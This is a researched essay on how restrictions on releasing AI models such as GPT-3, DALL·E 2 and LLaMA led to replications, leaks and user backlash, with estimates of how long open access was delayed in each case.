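Meta built OPT-175B to replicate GPT-3. It argued in its paper that restricted access had kept researchers from understanding how large language models work and from making them less biased and toxic. Meta published its training code and the smaller OPT models, but anyone who wanted the largest one had to apply and have at least one relevant research publication. Perhaps a thousand people qualified. This met the academics' complaint, but the largest model's weights were still not open.

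The AI company Hugging Face and two French supercomputing organisations started BigScience, a research workshop. Hundreds of researchers took part, including some EleutherAI members, and French agencies gave about €3 million worth of time on a public supercomputer. When BigScience announced its large language model, BLOOM, it said that universities, charities and small companies found it hard to build, study or even use such models because only a few industrial laboratories had full access to them. BigScience wanted to change that, and it let anyone download BLOOM's weights.

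### Cottier's study of nine models

The best evidence on how fast GPT-3's abilities spread comes from Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a set of case studies that Ben Cottier finished in late 2022. He examined GPT-3 and eight similar models, including all three in the table. He used papers and conversations with researchers to work out when the developers trained each model, what it cost, how many people worked on it and what they published. Most of the figures are his best guesses, with ranges he thought 90 percent likely to contain the true value.

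He counted a model as GPT-3-like if it had a similar design and its training took at least 10²³ arithmetic operations, about a third of what GPT-3 used. Seven of the nine models qualified, but GPT-NeoX-20B did not. A replication had to use the same design and score within 2 percent of the original on the same tests. OPT-175B barely met that standard, with accuracy about 2 percent lower on average over 14 tests. It came out 23 months after the GPT-3 paper.

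DeepMind, Google's sister company in London, finished training Gopher in December 2020, seven months after the GPT-3 paper, and it outperformed GPT-3 on most tests. DeepMind did not announce Gopher until a year later and withheld the weights, partly to limit the spread of a model that could do harm. OpenAI's head start over its best-equipped rival was therefore short, but the public was still waiting for a comparable model after more than three times as long.

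Cottier also estimated how much cheaper the second model was.

| | GPT-3 | OPT-175B |
|---|---|---|
| Computing for the final training run | $12 million ($5–33 million) | $1.7 million ($1.5–2.3 million) |
| All computing, including tests and failed attempts | $49 million ($15–130 million) | $6 million ($4–10 million) |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |

Most of the saving came from newer chips, which were up to six times as efficient as those OpenAI had used. Meta also kept its chips busier, and it could draw on two years of published research and free software.

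OpenAI's secrecy about code and data hindered these projects less than the price of computing did. Cottier estimated that if OpenAI had published its training code beforehand, EleutherAI would have finished GPT-NeoX-20B about two months sooner (one to six months) and Meta would have finished OPT-175B about two weeks sooner (one to six weeks). The lack of a suitable dataset, and of code to prepare one, delayed EleutherAI by another four weeks (one to ten weeks). EleutherAI's two delays add up to about three months of its nineteen-month project.

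The GPT-3 paper helped people copy the model by giving the settings OpenAI had used in training, which developers otherwise have to find through expensive trial and error. EleutherAI could not afford that search for its 20-billion-parameter model, so it took its settings from GPT-3's, which probably saved it two weeks (between zero and six). Cottier estimated that knowing the settings saved about 8 percent (1 to 20 percent) of the computing cost of a full-sized copy.

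### Publicity and ordinary research

Cottier ranked publicity about GPT-3's abilities first among the things that had sped up the spread of GPT-3-like models. Sponsored computing came second and free software for training large models third.

OpenAI deliberately kept the GPT-3 paper dull and did not write its usual blog post, and for six weeks few people outside the field paid attention. Google searches for GPT-3 stayed at 1 or 2 percent of their peak until 11 July 2020, then rose suddenly and peaked between 19 and 25 July. The Twitter posts that drew the most attention came from people with early access to the API, who were showing that GPT-3 could write working code.

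The attention came from what people did with the model, not from OpenAI's refusal to publish it, so this was not a Streisand effect. But when a developer lets a few thousand people use a model, those people show rivals that it is worth building, which is a weakness of served access. Their demonstrations also bring in customers, so the developer has little reason to discourage them.

Cottier's best guess was that GPT-3 sped up work on large language models at DeepMind and Google by six months, though it could have been anywhere from one to eighteen. He could not tell whether the cause was inside knowledge, the paper or the excitement that followed. Geoffrey Irving, who worked on Gopher, told him that DeepMind had started scaling up its models before GPT-3 but that GPT-3 added "an organizational push". Iulia Turc, a former Google engineer, thought GPT-3 was impressive engineering but not a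 surprise.

Most of the early rivals came from ordinary research rather than protest. Cottier found nine GPT-3-like models that predated OPT-175B and came from what he called incremental research, in which developers adjust an existing method to try to get a better result. DeepMind made its model larger, Naver trained one in Korean, and the Israeli company AI21 Labs gave its model a bigger vocabulary. Researchers have good reasons to prefer this to copying, since a new result is easier to publish and more useful to their employers.

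No developer made the weights of any of these nine models widely available. AI21 Labs and the Chinese company Inspur offered APIs, and Turc said that ethical concerns were the main reason Google had held back a chatbot model called LaMDA. OpenAI's rivals copied its technology and also its caution, or at least its business model. Any one of these companies could have ended the public's wait by publishing its weights, and their decisions not to probably lengthened that wait by more than any protest shortened it.

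Publicity also explains why secrecy before an announcement can work better than a restriction afterwards. Cottier estimated that OpenAI could have published the GPT-3 paper about four months earlier than it did, and that DeepMind could have published Gopher nine months earlier. Both developers seem to have waited partly to slow the spread of the technology. Outsiders did not know about these delays, so they could not object to them, try to get around them, or check the developers' reasons.

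### How much of this was backlash?

EleutherAI's Stella Biderman said in a statement to the US Senate that the group's founders believed the non-release of GPT-3 "stifled innovation", and that they had trained their own models to solve this problem. They started within weeks of the API's launch. According to the group's own history, they also had less principled reasons. They had free chips, were stuck at home in a pandemic and thought the project would be fun. CoreWeave wanted to test its hardware and learn what customers would need to train large models, and Biderman told members that the company liked the idea of "breaking Microsoft's monopoly".

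OpenAI's decision to keep GPT-3 closed caused EleutherAI's project, whether its members were angry, curious or bored, because nobody would have spent a year and a half copying a model they could have downloaded. The decision is a less obvious cause of the Meta and BigScience projects. Those began about a year or more later, when many companies had similar models, and Meta and BigScience were objecting to the industry's habits as much as to GPT-3.

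The three projects had little effect on the date of open access, at least for the full model. Users found OPT-175B noticeably worse than GPT-3 at practical tasks, and Cottier later wrote that if he were starting his study again, he would probably not call it a successful replication. He added that OPT-175B and BLOOM were both very likely much less capable than GPT-3 overall. GLM-130B, a Chinese model, was probably better than GPT-3, but in November 2022 people still needed approval to download it. By then the net delay in open access had passed 29 months, and none of the projects had yet ended it.

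The estimates are different for weaker models. In June 2021, a little over a year after the GPT-3 paper, EleutherAI released GPT-J, which roughly matched one of the smaller versions of GPT-3. Without EleutherAI, the public would probably have waited for Meta's open 13-billion-parameter model, which was available by early February 2022 at the latest. The gross delay was therefore up to 20 months, the net delay about 12, and the reactance effect (the difference between them) up to 8. This assumes that Meta's model was at least as good as GPT-J and that Meta would have published it even without EleutherAI.

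EleutherAI also held back to some extent. One participant later said that the group stopped at 20 billion parameters partly to avoid speeding up a race to build more powerful models, which fits its promise never to release a model of truly unprecedented size. That can't be the whole explanation, because the group had announced in January 2021 that it would train a model on GPT-3's scale, and a lack of chips prevented it. Black, who did most of the work on GPT-NeoX-20B, told Cottier there was a 40 to 50 percent chance that the team had the skill for a full copy and lacked only the computing power.

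After February 2022 the volunteers began to leave, for reasons that had little to do with restraint. EleutherAI recalls that it was teaching people skills worth hundreds of thousands of dollars a year and then asking them to work for free. Leahy left to found a safety company called Conjecture, and Gao joined OpenAI. By the end of the year other organisations had published larger models, so those who remained turned to studying how such models work. The group had earlier offered the partly trained versions of GPT-NeoX-20B, which are useful for that research, to anyone who asked, but received no serious requests.

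Cottier nonetheless expected this kind of reactive openness to continue for at least another five years.

### Why the wait was longer than for GPT-2

Money accounts for most of the difference. One training run for Gokaslan and Cohen's copy of GPT-2 cost about $50,000 in computing. The final run for GPT-3 cost about 240 times as much, and even Meta's cheaper copy cost 34 times as much. Google's free chips had been enough for two students in 2019 but were not enough for GPT-3, and the next sponsor ran into a shortage.

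The second obstacle was skill. Training a model of this size means splitting it across hundreds of chips and keeping them working together for weeks. Cottier estimated that with a total computing budget of $2 million, only the top three to seven laboratories could have copied GPT-3 by May 2022. With $10 million, which would pay for more mistakes, four people with two years of relevant experience between them might have done it. Few people with that experience worked outside the companies that already had such models.

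OpenAI also released less than it had in 2019. It published no code or smaller model for GPT-3, although Cottier's figures suggest that this added months rather than years to the wait. Unlike with GPT-2, there was also no final release to expect.

The API probably reduced the pressure too. Few outsiders had been able to use the full GPT-2 before its release, but many who wanted to use GPT-3 could get access after a wait, and after November 2021 most did not have to wait. They still could not examine the model's internals or retrain it freely, but they could test its behaviour and build products with it, so fewer people had a reason to spend millions of dollars on an alternative.

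The cost of matching GPT-3 was already falling. In March 2022 DeepMind researchers showed that developers had been making their models too large and training them on too little text. Cottier calculated that a model with about 15 billion parameters could match GPT-3 with a third of the computing if it was trained on about four times as much text. An organisation with its own chips could do the final training run for around $290,000 ($120,000 to $780,000). EleutherAI had already trained a model larger than 15 billion parameters, and in December 2022 Cottier thought that a similar group could copy GPT-3 if it collected enough text.

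## Image generators: DALL·E 2, Stable Diffusion and a filter that users rejected, 2022

OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2 had an open rival, Stable Diffusion, in less than five months, while the public was still waiting for an open equal to GPT-3. Stability AI, the start-up that released Stable Diffusion, then restricted its own model and faced a backlash from users.

### OpenAI's limits on DALL·E 2

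OpenAI announced DALL·E 2 on 6 April 2022. The model turns a written description into a picture and can edit existing pictures. OpenAI published a paper about the method but kept the weights private. In February, it had asked 23 outside researchers to look for flaws in the model. Vox's *A new AI draws delightful and not-so-delightful images* (2022) reports that one of their main suggestions was to give access to trusted users first. OpenAI did so and then widened access in steps.

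| Date in 2022 | Who could use DALL·E 2 |
|---|---|
| April | About 400 people, including OpenAI staff, academics and artists, for non-commercial purposes |
| 18 May | Up to 1,000 more people a week from the waiting list |
| 20 July | A million people from the list, invited over several weeks and free to sell their images |
| 28 September | Anyone who signed up |

The content rules banned violent, adult and political images, among others. OpenAI removed the most explicit pictures from the training data, filtered requests, and used both people and software to watch for misuse. OpenAI's *DALL·E now available in beta* (2022) says the company rejected uploads showing realistic faces, and requests for the likeness of public figures, to prevent deception. OpenAI said it used the waiting list to learn what the model could do and gain confidence in its safeguards before adding users.

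The safeguards seem to have worked on DALL·E 2 itself. *DALL·E 2 research preview update* (Jang, 2022) reported that OpenAI's systems had flagged fewer than 0.05 percent of the images that users downloaded or shared publicly. Reviewers confirmed about 30 percent of those as violations, so at most about 15 images in 100,000 were known to break the rules. However, the users were hand-picked, and the figures leave out any violations the systems missed. After the waiting list had ended, Casper, Christoffersen and Yew wrote in *OpenAI developed DALLE-2. Then StabilityAI made an open source copycat* that they still knew of no clear case of someone making the model produce particularly offensive content.

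### DALL·E mini and LAION

Work on open alternatives began more than a year before DALL·E 2. In January 2021 OpenAI showed the first DALL·E but did not publish the full model. It did publish CLIP, a model that scores how well a caption fits a picture.

Boris Dayma and several other programmers built DALL·E mini, a small imitation of OpenAI's DALL·E, in July 2021 at an event where Google lent participants its AI chips. Its pictures were crude, but it became a craze in June 2022, while most people who wanted DALL·E 2 were still waiting for access. OpenAI asked for a name change, and the model became Craiyon.

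LAION, a group of volunteers, worked on the training data. Its co-founder Christoph Schuhmann, a German schoolteacher, told MLcon, a machine-learning conference, that the quality of the first DALL·E had shocked him. He asked on chat servers what it would take to make an open copy. Other people had already written the code but lacked captioned pictures, so in spring 2021 he began collecting them from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. After about three months the volunteers had 413 million.

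In *LAION-400M*, Schuhmann, Vencu and colleagues (2021) justified the project by noting that companies had built huge datasets of this kind and rarely released them. The next dataset, LAION-5B, had 5.85 billion pairs of images and captions and came out at the end of March 2022, according to *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023). In *LAION-5B*, Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) complained that research had "pooled into a small number of industrial research labs". The volunteers had started with about 50 billion pictures and used OpenAI's CLIP to discard those that did not match their captions. *LAION Roars* puts the cost of assembling the data at roughly $10,000.

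Closed laboratories also benefited from LAION's data. Google trained its image generator, Imagen, partly on LAION-400M. Imagen outperformed DALL·E 2 on a standard test, and Google did not publish its weights.

### From latent diffusion to Stable Diffusion

The method behind Stable Diffusion came from a university group in Munich and Heidelberg. A diffusion model learns by predicting the random noise that developers add to pictures. It can then start from pure noise and remove a little at a time until a new picture remains. Doing this pixel by pixel takes a lot of computing. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, noted that training the best such models often took hundreds of days on a single graphics chip.

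They solved this by compressing each picture first and running the diffusion on the compressed version. In Stable Diffusion, a picture of 512 by 512 pixels with three colour values each, or 786,432 numbers, becomes a grid of 64 by 64 points with four values each, or 16,384. The computationally demanding part of the model therefore handles a forty-eighth as many numbers. A second network turns the result back into a full picture.

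The group wanted people without large computers to be able to use diffusion models, and it published its trained models. By April 2022 these included a text-to-image model trained on LAION-400M.

Emad Mostaque, a former hedge fund manager who founded Stability AI, funded a bigger version. Around the end of 2021 he had offered LAION free computing, saying he wanted to create a company like OpenAI but truly open. In May 2022 he told Schuhmann he would like to support Robin Rombach, lead author on the latent diffusion paper, in the same way. Schuhmann then sent Rombach a selection of LAION's most attractive pictures.

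Stability AI also staged its release, though briefly. On 10 August it offered the weights to researchers, and just over a thousand received them, according to ETCentric's *Stability AI Releases Stable Diffusion Text-to-Image Generator* (2022). Casper and colleagues report that someone leaked the weights a few days before the public release on 22 August. The licence forbade various harmful uses, and the software included a safety filter, but anyone running the model at home could switch the filter off. People soon used the model to make pornography, and Reddit banned several forums devoted to it.

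### Was Stable Diffusion a reaction to OpenAI's limits?

Casper and colleagues call Stable Diffusion a copycat and argue that OpenAI should have foreseen it. They say OpenAI proved that such a model was possible and published many details of its method, which made it easier for others to raise money for versions with weaker safeguards. They write that Stability AI confirmed DALL·E 2 was a principal inspiration. The company's *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement* credits insights from DALL·E 2, along with Google's Imagen and other work.

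OpenAI had briefly considered this danger. According to Vox, the company warned in its risk document that the preview "could motivate various actors to increase their investment in related technologies".

The strongest version of the copycat argument doesn't fit the dates. Rombach and colleagues published their method four months before DALL·E 2. By the time DALL·E 2 appeared, LAION-5B was out and Mostaque had decided on an open rival to OpenAI. In PetaPixel's *‘So Many Things Don’t Add Up’* (2023), Björn Ommer, who led the university group, disputes Stability AI's part in the invention, saying the company "jumped on this wagon only later on". Mostaque replied that his company had always described itself as a collaborator. Still, he made his offer to Rombach about a month after DALL·E 2 appeared, so OpenAI's success may have sped up the funding. That would be an effect of the publicity, which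 OpenAI would also have had if it had released the weights.

The reaction to the first DALL·E is much clearer. LAION's Jenia Jitsev said in Helmholtz's *Artificial Intelligence for All!* (2023) that when OpenAI presented the model, LAION's founders immediately wanted a free version that scientists could study properly. Like EleutherAI's volunteers, they would have had little reason to start copying a model they could download. It is harder to tell when Mostaque became angry. Smith (2023) interviewed him for *OpenAI’s actions 'fundamentally wrong', says Stability AI’s Emad Mostaque* five months after the release, when he also had a company to promote.

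The net delay was 138 days if OpenAI would otherwise have published DALL·E 2's weights on 6 April and if Stable Diffusion was as good. Both assumptions are questionable. OpenAI might have kept the weights private for commercial reasons, since it had also kept the first DALL·E private and its chief executive, Sam Altman, already hoped to launch DALL·E 2 as a product that summer. The Decoder's *Training cost for Stable Diffusion was just $600,000* judged DALL·E 2 the better model at the time.

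The limits on DALL·E 2 itself caused little of the reactance effect, because the open projects were already so far along. But LAION began as a response to the earlier model, and without it Rombach's group would have needed another equally large source of captioned pictures. The backlash against that earlier model therefore probably shortened the public's wait for an open alternative to DALL·E 2, perhaps by many months.

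### How much the low cost mattered

Training Stable Diffusion took about 150,000 chip-hours on NVIDIA A100s, or a little over three weeks on the 256 chips the team used. Mostaque put the cost at $600,000 at market prices, about a third of the cost of Meta's final training run for its copy of GPT-3. He guessed that DALL·E 2 had taken a million hours.

The cost of training soon fell further. Clark (2023), in *Import AI 328*, puts the original cost at about $300,000, also citing Mostaque, and reports that the start-up Mosaic had trained a similar model for under $50,000 by May 2023. *Stretching Each Dollar*, a later paper from Sony's AI researchers, describes a competitive model trained for $1,890.

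Stability AI was unusual in having a commercial reason to give its weights away. Fortune (2024) reports that Mostaque's pitch of an "open" alternative to OpenAI quickly won over two leading investment firms, and in October 2022 the company announced $101 million in funding. The low cost explains how one enthusiastic funder could be enough, but not why anyone published, since many companies could have spent $600,000 and Google did not release its better model.

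Users also had more reason to want these weights than GPT-3's, because Stable Diffusion ran on a home graphics card with less than 10 gigabytes of memory, while a model of GPT-3's size needed a rack of expensive chips. OpenAI had also unintentionally contributed to Stable Diffusion, since OpenAI's CLIP model was used to filter the training data and a larger version of CLIP processed users' prompts.

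### Did competition make OpenAI loosen its limits?

OpenAI dropped the DALL·E 2 waiting list 37 days after Stable Diffusion's public release. Gizmodo noted that other systems had by then caught up with DALL·E 2, at least in popularity. The list had lasted less than six months, compared with seventeen months for GPT-3, which no open model matched at the time.

In *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022), OpenAI instead credited stronger filters and new methods of detecting misuse, which it had developed by watching how people used the model. *DALL-E Waitlist* (2022) adds that OpenAI had relaxed its limit on faces because of better safety software.

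The earlier steps partly support OpenAI's account. It began inviting a million people and allowing commercial use in July, before Stability AI had released any weights. But competition was a concern from the start. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's head of policy research, told Vox in the spring that some colleagues were eager to get DALL·E 2 out because "others were catching up". Competition probably sped up an opening that OpenAI already planned, perhaps by weeks or a few months.

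It did not persuade OpenAI to publish the weights or drop its content rules. Years later, OpenAI was still screening both requests and finished images in ChatGPT Images 2.0.

### Pressure from Congress

Stable Diffusion's release also prompted calls for tighter restrictions. On 20 September 2022 Anna Eshoo, a Democratic member of Congress from Silicon Valley, wrote to the White House's national security adviser and its science office. She objected that people had used the model to make pornography, some of it showing real people, and pictures of beaten Asian women. She urged the officials to act against the release of unsafe models like this one and suggested export controls as one option.

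Eshoo's letter did not lead to export controls on Stable Diffusion, but Stability AI became more cautious. It held back version 1.5, and in October its chief information officer, Daniel Jeffries, explained that regulators and the public had asked for a stronger focus on security. He did not name Eshoo, so her letter may have been only part of the pressure.

Stability AI could not enforce the delay. Runway, a start-up whose researcher Patrick Esser had helped create the model, published version 1.5 on 20 October. Stability AI asked Hugging Face, which hosted the file, to remove it, then withdrew the request.

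### Stable Diffusion 2.0

For the next version, released on 24 November, Stability AI removed adult images before training. A classifier estimated the probability that each picture was unsafe, and the developers kept only pictures scoring below 0.1. This is harder for users to undo than a filter that checks finished pictures, because they have to retrain the model on new images instead of just switching the filter off.

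Mostaque's main concern was child sexual abuse material. A model that has learned to draw both children and sexual content can combine them, so he argued that an open model had to exclude one of them.

Many users were furious, and complained on Reddit and the company's chat server that Stability AI had crippled the model. They found that it now drew human bodies badly and was much worse at imitating celebrities and living artists. The filter was only partly responsible. The developers had also replaced OpenAI's CLIP with a version trained on LAION's data, and the new version had learned less about many famous names. The two changes arrived together, and users treated both as censorship.

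Some of the complaints were about quality as much as freedom. The strict threshold had removed many harmless pictures of people. OpenAI had run into a similar problem with DALL·E 2, when filtering sexual content from the training data made the model produce fewer images of women in general.

Many users went back to version 1.5, which remained popular for years. Resisting this way was easy because they already had the old weights on their own computers, unlike users of GPT-3 or DALL·E 2. The filter therefore did not delay access to the earlier model's abilities. It could only keep adult content out of whatever improvements version 2.0 offered.

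Stability AI partly gave in on 7 December, thirteen days after releasing version 2.0. It acknowledged that the filter had been too strict and published version 2.1, made by training version 2.0 further. For the last 155,000 training steps, the developers raised the filter's threshold from 0.1 to 0.98, so they excluded only pictures that the classifier rated as almost certainly unsafe. The most explicit material stayed out, and the new version produced better images of people.

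That did not satisfy a group called Unstable Diffusion, which wanted a model without such limits. In December it raised about $56,000 on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter, which suspended the campaign later that month. The filter gave the group a good argument for donations, but the group already existed. Reddit had banned its forum, among others, before version 2.0 appeared. The $56,000 was less than a tenth of Mostaque's estimate for training the original Stable Diffusion, though retraining version 1.5 on explicit pictures would have cost far less than starting again.

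## Meta's LLaMA: weights for approved researchers only, then a leak, 2023

In February 2023 Meta announced four language models called LLaMA and sent the weights to researchers whose applications it approved. This was more open than OpenAI's hosted access but more restricted than Stability AI's public download. Within about a week, someone had posted the files on the message board 4chan. Anyone could now download LLaMA, but companies still had no legal right to build products with it, so two groups spent months building replacements.

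### Meta's terms

The four models had 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion parameters. Meta trained them on an unusually large amount of text for their size, following DeepMind's 2022 finding. In Meta's tests, the 13-billion-parameter version beat GPT-3 on most benchmarks with less than a tenth as many parameters.

Meta's *Introducing LLaMA*, published on 24 February 2023, limited access to the model "to maintain integrity and prevent misuse". The licence allowed only noncommercial research, and Meta would approve applicants from universities, governments, civil society and industrial laboratories case by case. In the same announcement, Meta repeated the complaint about other companies' restricted access that it had made when it released its earlier model, OPT-175B.

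Meta had required similar approval for OPT-175B, but not for the smaller OPT models. It required approval for even the smallest LLaMA model. Each approved researcher received a complete copy, so Meta depended on every recipient to keep the files private.

### The leak

A download link for LLaMA appeared on 4chan on Friday 3 March. The Verge's *Meta’s powerful AI language model has leaked online* reports that the engineer Matthew Di Ferrante compared the leaked files with Meta's official ones and found they matched. Someone also proposed adding the link to Meta's web page for the LLaMA code, which Analytics India Magazine's *Meta’s LLaMA Leaked to the Public, Thanks To 4chan* describes as mocking the application process.

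According to Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*, this was the first time a major technology company's proprietary AI model had leaked to the public. Meta did not deny the leak. It said some people had tried to get around the approval process, but that its strategy still balanced "responsibility and openness". It also asked the code-hosting site GitHub to remove a copy on copyright grounds.

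In CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online*, Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution said Meta was now "in the worst place of all". Most of the public still had little access, but any malicious person who looked for the model could get it. Even some supporters of open models disliked the leak. EleutherAI's Stella Biderman, whose group had tried to rebuild GPT-3, told The Verge that ignoring a developer's good-faith conditions would make it harder for others to release models.

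If Meta's test results are reliable, the leak also gave the public its first downloadable model as capable as GPT-3, about 33 months after OpenAI published the GPT-3 paper.

### Laptops and Alpaca

The leaked model was hard to use at first because it could continue text but had not been trained to hold a conversation, and its larger versions needed expensive chips. Both problems eased considerably within ten days.

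On 10 March Georgi Gerganov, a developer in Bulgaria, released llama.cpp, a program meant to run LLaMA on a MacBook. It stores each weight in 4 bits, which loses some precision but shrinks the 7-billion-parameter model to about 4 gigabytes. In *Large language models are having their Stable Diffusion moment*, Willison (2023) described running that model on his laptop the same night and the 13-billion one the next morning. He had expected to wait a few more years to run anything like GPT-3 on his own hardware. By 13 March other people had the smallest model working on a Raspberry Pi, a tiny hobbyist computer, and on a phone, though the phone took 26 seconds to produce each piece of a word.

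Also on 13 March, researchers at Stanford University announced Alpaca, a version of the smallest LLaMA model trained to follow instructions. Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) explained in *Alpaca* that academics had no easily accessible model close to OpenAI's best, so they could not properly study the faults of such systems. The team started with 175 instructions and answers written by people, and had an OpenAI model produce 52,000 more in the same style for less than $500. Training LLaMA on these examples took three hours and cost less than $100. In a small blind comparison, five students on the team preferred Alpaca's answer 90 times and the OpenAI model's 89 times. The students also wrote that Alpaca often made things up.

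VentureBeat reported that Stanford was among the institutions Meta had approved, so Alpaca didn't depend on the leak. The team respected Meta's terms, banning commercial use and asking Meta for guidance before releasing any weights. It later closed its public demonstration, citing the cost and the weakness of its content filters. But it had published its data and method, so anyone with the leaked weights could make something similar. Other users made versions without the refusals that developers build into chatbots. They were responding to limits on what models would say rather than to Meta's limits on who could have them.

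### Rebuilding LLaMA to escape its licence

Together AI, a start-up, announced RedPajama, a project to reproduce LLaMA, on 17 April with partners that included research groups at Stanford and ETH Zurich. The company said LLaMA and everything built from it, including Alpaca, were available only for non-commercial research. The partners wanted a version that companies could use and whose training researchers could inspect.

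The partners first assembled a similar dataset of 1.2 trillion tokens, or pieces of words, using Meta's roughly paragraph-long descriptions of its seven sources. *RedPajama* (Weber, Fu and colleagues, 2024) lists details they had to guess, such as which copies of the web archive Common Crawl Meta had used. They then trained models with 3 and 7 billion parameters on Summit, a supercomputer at an American national laboratory. The larger model scored 4.1 points below the LLaMA model of the same size on a standard set of tests. The team attributed the lower score partly to Summit's older chips, which could not use the number format modern training relies on, and partly to the gaps in Meta's description.

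Xinyang Geng and Hao Liu, two researchers at Berkeley, trained a separate copy of LLaMA, called OpenLLaMA, on the RedPajama data. They published a partly trained version on 2 May and a 13-billion-parameter model by 19 June, under a licence that allowed commercial use, according to The Decoder's *OpenLLaMA is a fully open-source LLM, now ready for business* (2023). OpenLM Research's *OpenLLaMA* gives the finished 7-billion-parameter model an average score of 0.55, against 0.53 for Meta's. Geng and Liu had dropped two tests on which their model did suspiciously well, so it is safest to call the two models about equal.

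Google's programme of free chips, which had also supported both copies of GPT-2, provided part of the computing for OpenLLaMA. Stability AI paid for the 13-billion-parameter model, and Geng and Liu thanked Shivanshu Purohit, the EleutherAI engineer who had once been waiting for access to GPT-3, for helping to arrange that support.

Both projects were clearly reactions to Meta's terms, since they followed Meta's recipe and began within months of the announcement. They objected to the licence, which the leak had not changed. Neither project copied the 65-billion-parameter model.

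### The senators' letter

On 6 June two US senators criticised Meta for restricting LLaMA too little. Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, chaired the subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law, and Josh Hawley was its senior Republican. In a letter to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, they called the release "unrestrained and permissive" (Senator Josh Hawley's office, *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta, Warn of Misuse*, 2023). They wrote that Meta should have known the model would spread, and that it seemed not to have meaningfully assessed that risk.

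The senators also objected that LLaMA, when asked, wrote a note pretending to be someone's son in need of money, while ChatGPT refused. They accepted that open models could help safety research and keep a few companies from dominating AI. But they thought that, for the time being, developers could control abuse better by keeping models on their own servers. They asked Meta how many researchers it had approved, how it had vetted them, and whether it had considered offering an API instead.

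The senators requested answers by 15 June, but their letter had no legal force. About a week after they sent it, VentureBeat reported that Meta was planning to make its models available for commercial use, which would loosen the restriction further.

### Llama 2

Meta released Llama 2 on 18 July, six weeks after the senators' letter, free for research and commercial use. Meta (2023) argued that open models would let start-ups and researchers build things they could not afford to develop from scratch. In February it had cited preventing misuse as a reason to limit access, but it now wrote of open release that "we believe it's safer", because many outsiders could test the models, find problems and help fix them.

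Some limits remained. An acceptable use policy banned fraud, harassment and illegal uses, and Fortune (2023) reported that the licence treated companies with more than 700 million monthly users differently, which affected hardly anyone except Meta's largest rivals. Before release, Meta also had people inside and outside the company test the models with hostile prompts, and used the results in training.

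In its announcement, Meta did not mention the leak but cited more than 100,000 requests for access to the first LLaMA, far more than anyone could easily vet one by one. The replications may have given Meta another reason to change its terms. In March Willison had predicted that unless Meta relaxed the licence, LLaMA would mainly prove that such models could run at home, and people would move to something more open. By July OpenLLaMA was available as a more open alternative, at least in the smaller sizes. Meta had a commercial reason to respond because it wanted developers to build on its models, but there is no direct evidence that OpenLLaMA influenced the decision.

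### What the restriction bought

The delay has to be calculated separately for the leak and the licence, because people who obtained the files illicitly had to wait only for the files, while companies had to wait for permission to use them. Both calculations are based on the assumptions that Meta would otherwise have published LLaMA openly on 24 February, and that the public would have waited for Llama 2 if nobody had reacted to the restriction.

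| | Any copy, licensed or not | A copy that companies could legally use (7 and 13 billion parameters) |
|---|---|---|
| Open access without the restriction (r) | 24 February 2023 | 24 February 2023 |
| Open access with no reaction (n) | 18 July | 18 July |
| Actual open access (a) | 3 March | 19 June at the latest |
| Gross delay | 144 days | 144 days |
| Reactance effect | 137 days | at least 29 days |
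| Net delay | 7 days | at most 115 days |

The first date is reasonable for the small models, since Meta had published the small OPT models openly, but doubtful for the largest, which Meta might have kept behind an approval process anyway. The July date is also uncertain. If the leak or the replications pushed Meta to relax its terms, the gross delay and the reactance effect were both larger than the table shows.

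On these assumptions, the restriction delayed law-abiding companies up to sixteen times as long as it delayed anyone willing to use a leaked copy, which is the wrong way round for a measure meant to prevent misuse. The week's delay probably prevented little harm. When the model leaked, the security researcher Jeffrey Ladish predicted a flood of personalised spam and phishing, while Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan wrote that they knew of no documented cases of malicious use of language models. The senators' letter three months later cited only one plainly suspect use of LLaMA itself, which was to automate profiles and conversations on the dating app Tinder.

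### Was the leak a backlash?

The leak counts towards the reactance effect whatever the leaker's motive, and there would have been nothing to leak if Meta had published the weights. But there is little evidence that anger caused the leak. The leaker was anonymous and may not have been the person who mocked the application process on Meta's code page.

Shawn Presser, an independent researcher who helped spread the files, gave his reasons in an interview that he posted online as shawwn. He wanted to try the model, found the idea of sharing it "too enticing" to resist, and expected the benefits to far outweigh the harm. These motives are closer to curiosity and mischief than to protest. He also thought the leaker was an approved recipient, not a Meta employee.

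If he was right, the number of recipients may have mattered more than anyone's mood. In Commey's model of waiting times, each person with a copy adds slightly to the overall rate of leaking. If, for illustration, each recipient leaks at a rate of 0.01 per year, the expected wait for a leak is two years with 50 recipients, about five weeks with 1,000, and about a week with 5,000. Resentment could raise the rate for each person, but a long list makes an early leak likely even if almost everyone on it is content. The number of people Meta had approved, which the senators asked for, would therefore help explain the leak more than a survey of researchers' feelings would.

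The other cases fit this only partly. Stable Diffusion leaked within two weeks of going to about a thousand researchers. OPT-175B was released under similar rules in May 2022 and, if Vice was right to call LLaMA the first such leak, had stayed private for ten months. OPT-175B was also less attractive to steal because it was harder to run, whereas Presser estimated that even the largest LLaMA could run on a single rented chip costing about $2 an hour.

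### Meta's policy in late 2026

Meta later moved away from open weights for its best models, but had partly returned to them by late 2026. It announced Muse Spark, the first of its Muse models, in April 2026, and released Muse Glimmer, a small open model with 30 billion parameters, in August. On 15 October it published the weights of Muse Spark Open, which has 816 billion parameters. *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions* (Chen, 2026) notes that anyone can download the model from several public sites.

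According to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), the company gave this version extra safety training because the weights would be public, and first checked that it met the thresholds in Meta's rules for severe risks. Two linked high-end Macs can run it.

Meta's conditions for Muse Spark Open now mostly concern how people use the model. Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, lists an acceptable use policy, a requirement to display "Built with Muse", and a separate licence for companies that deploy the model and earn more than $20 million a month. He expects many users to ignore the licence and Meta to pursue only flagrant violations. He also thinks Muse Spark Open is a retrained version of Muse Spark 1.2, which was no longer the newest in its line. A few days earlier, Meta had announced its strongest models,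 Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full, but kept their weights private.

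## Anthropic's limits on use: Chinese-owned companies and the Pentagon, 2025 and 2026

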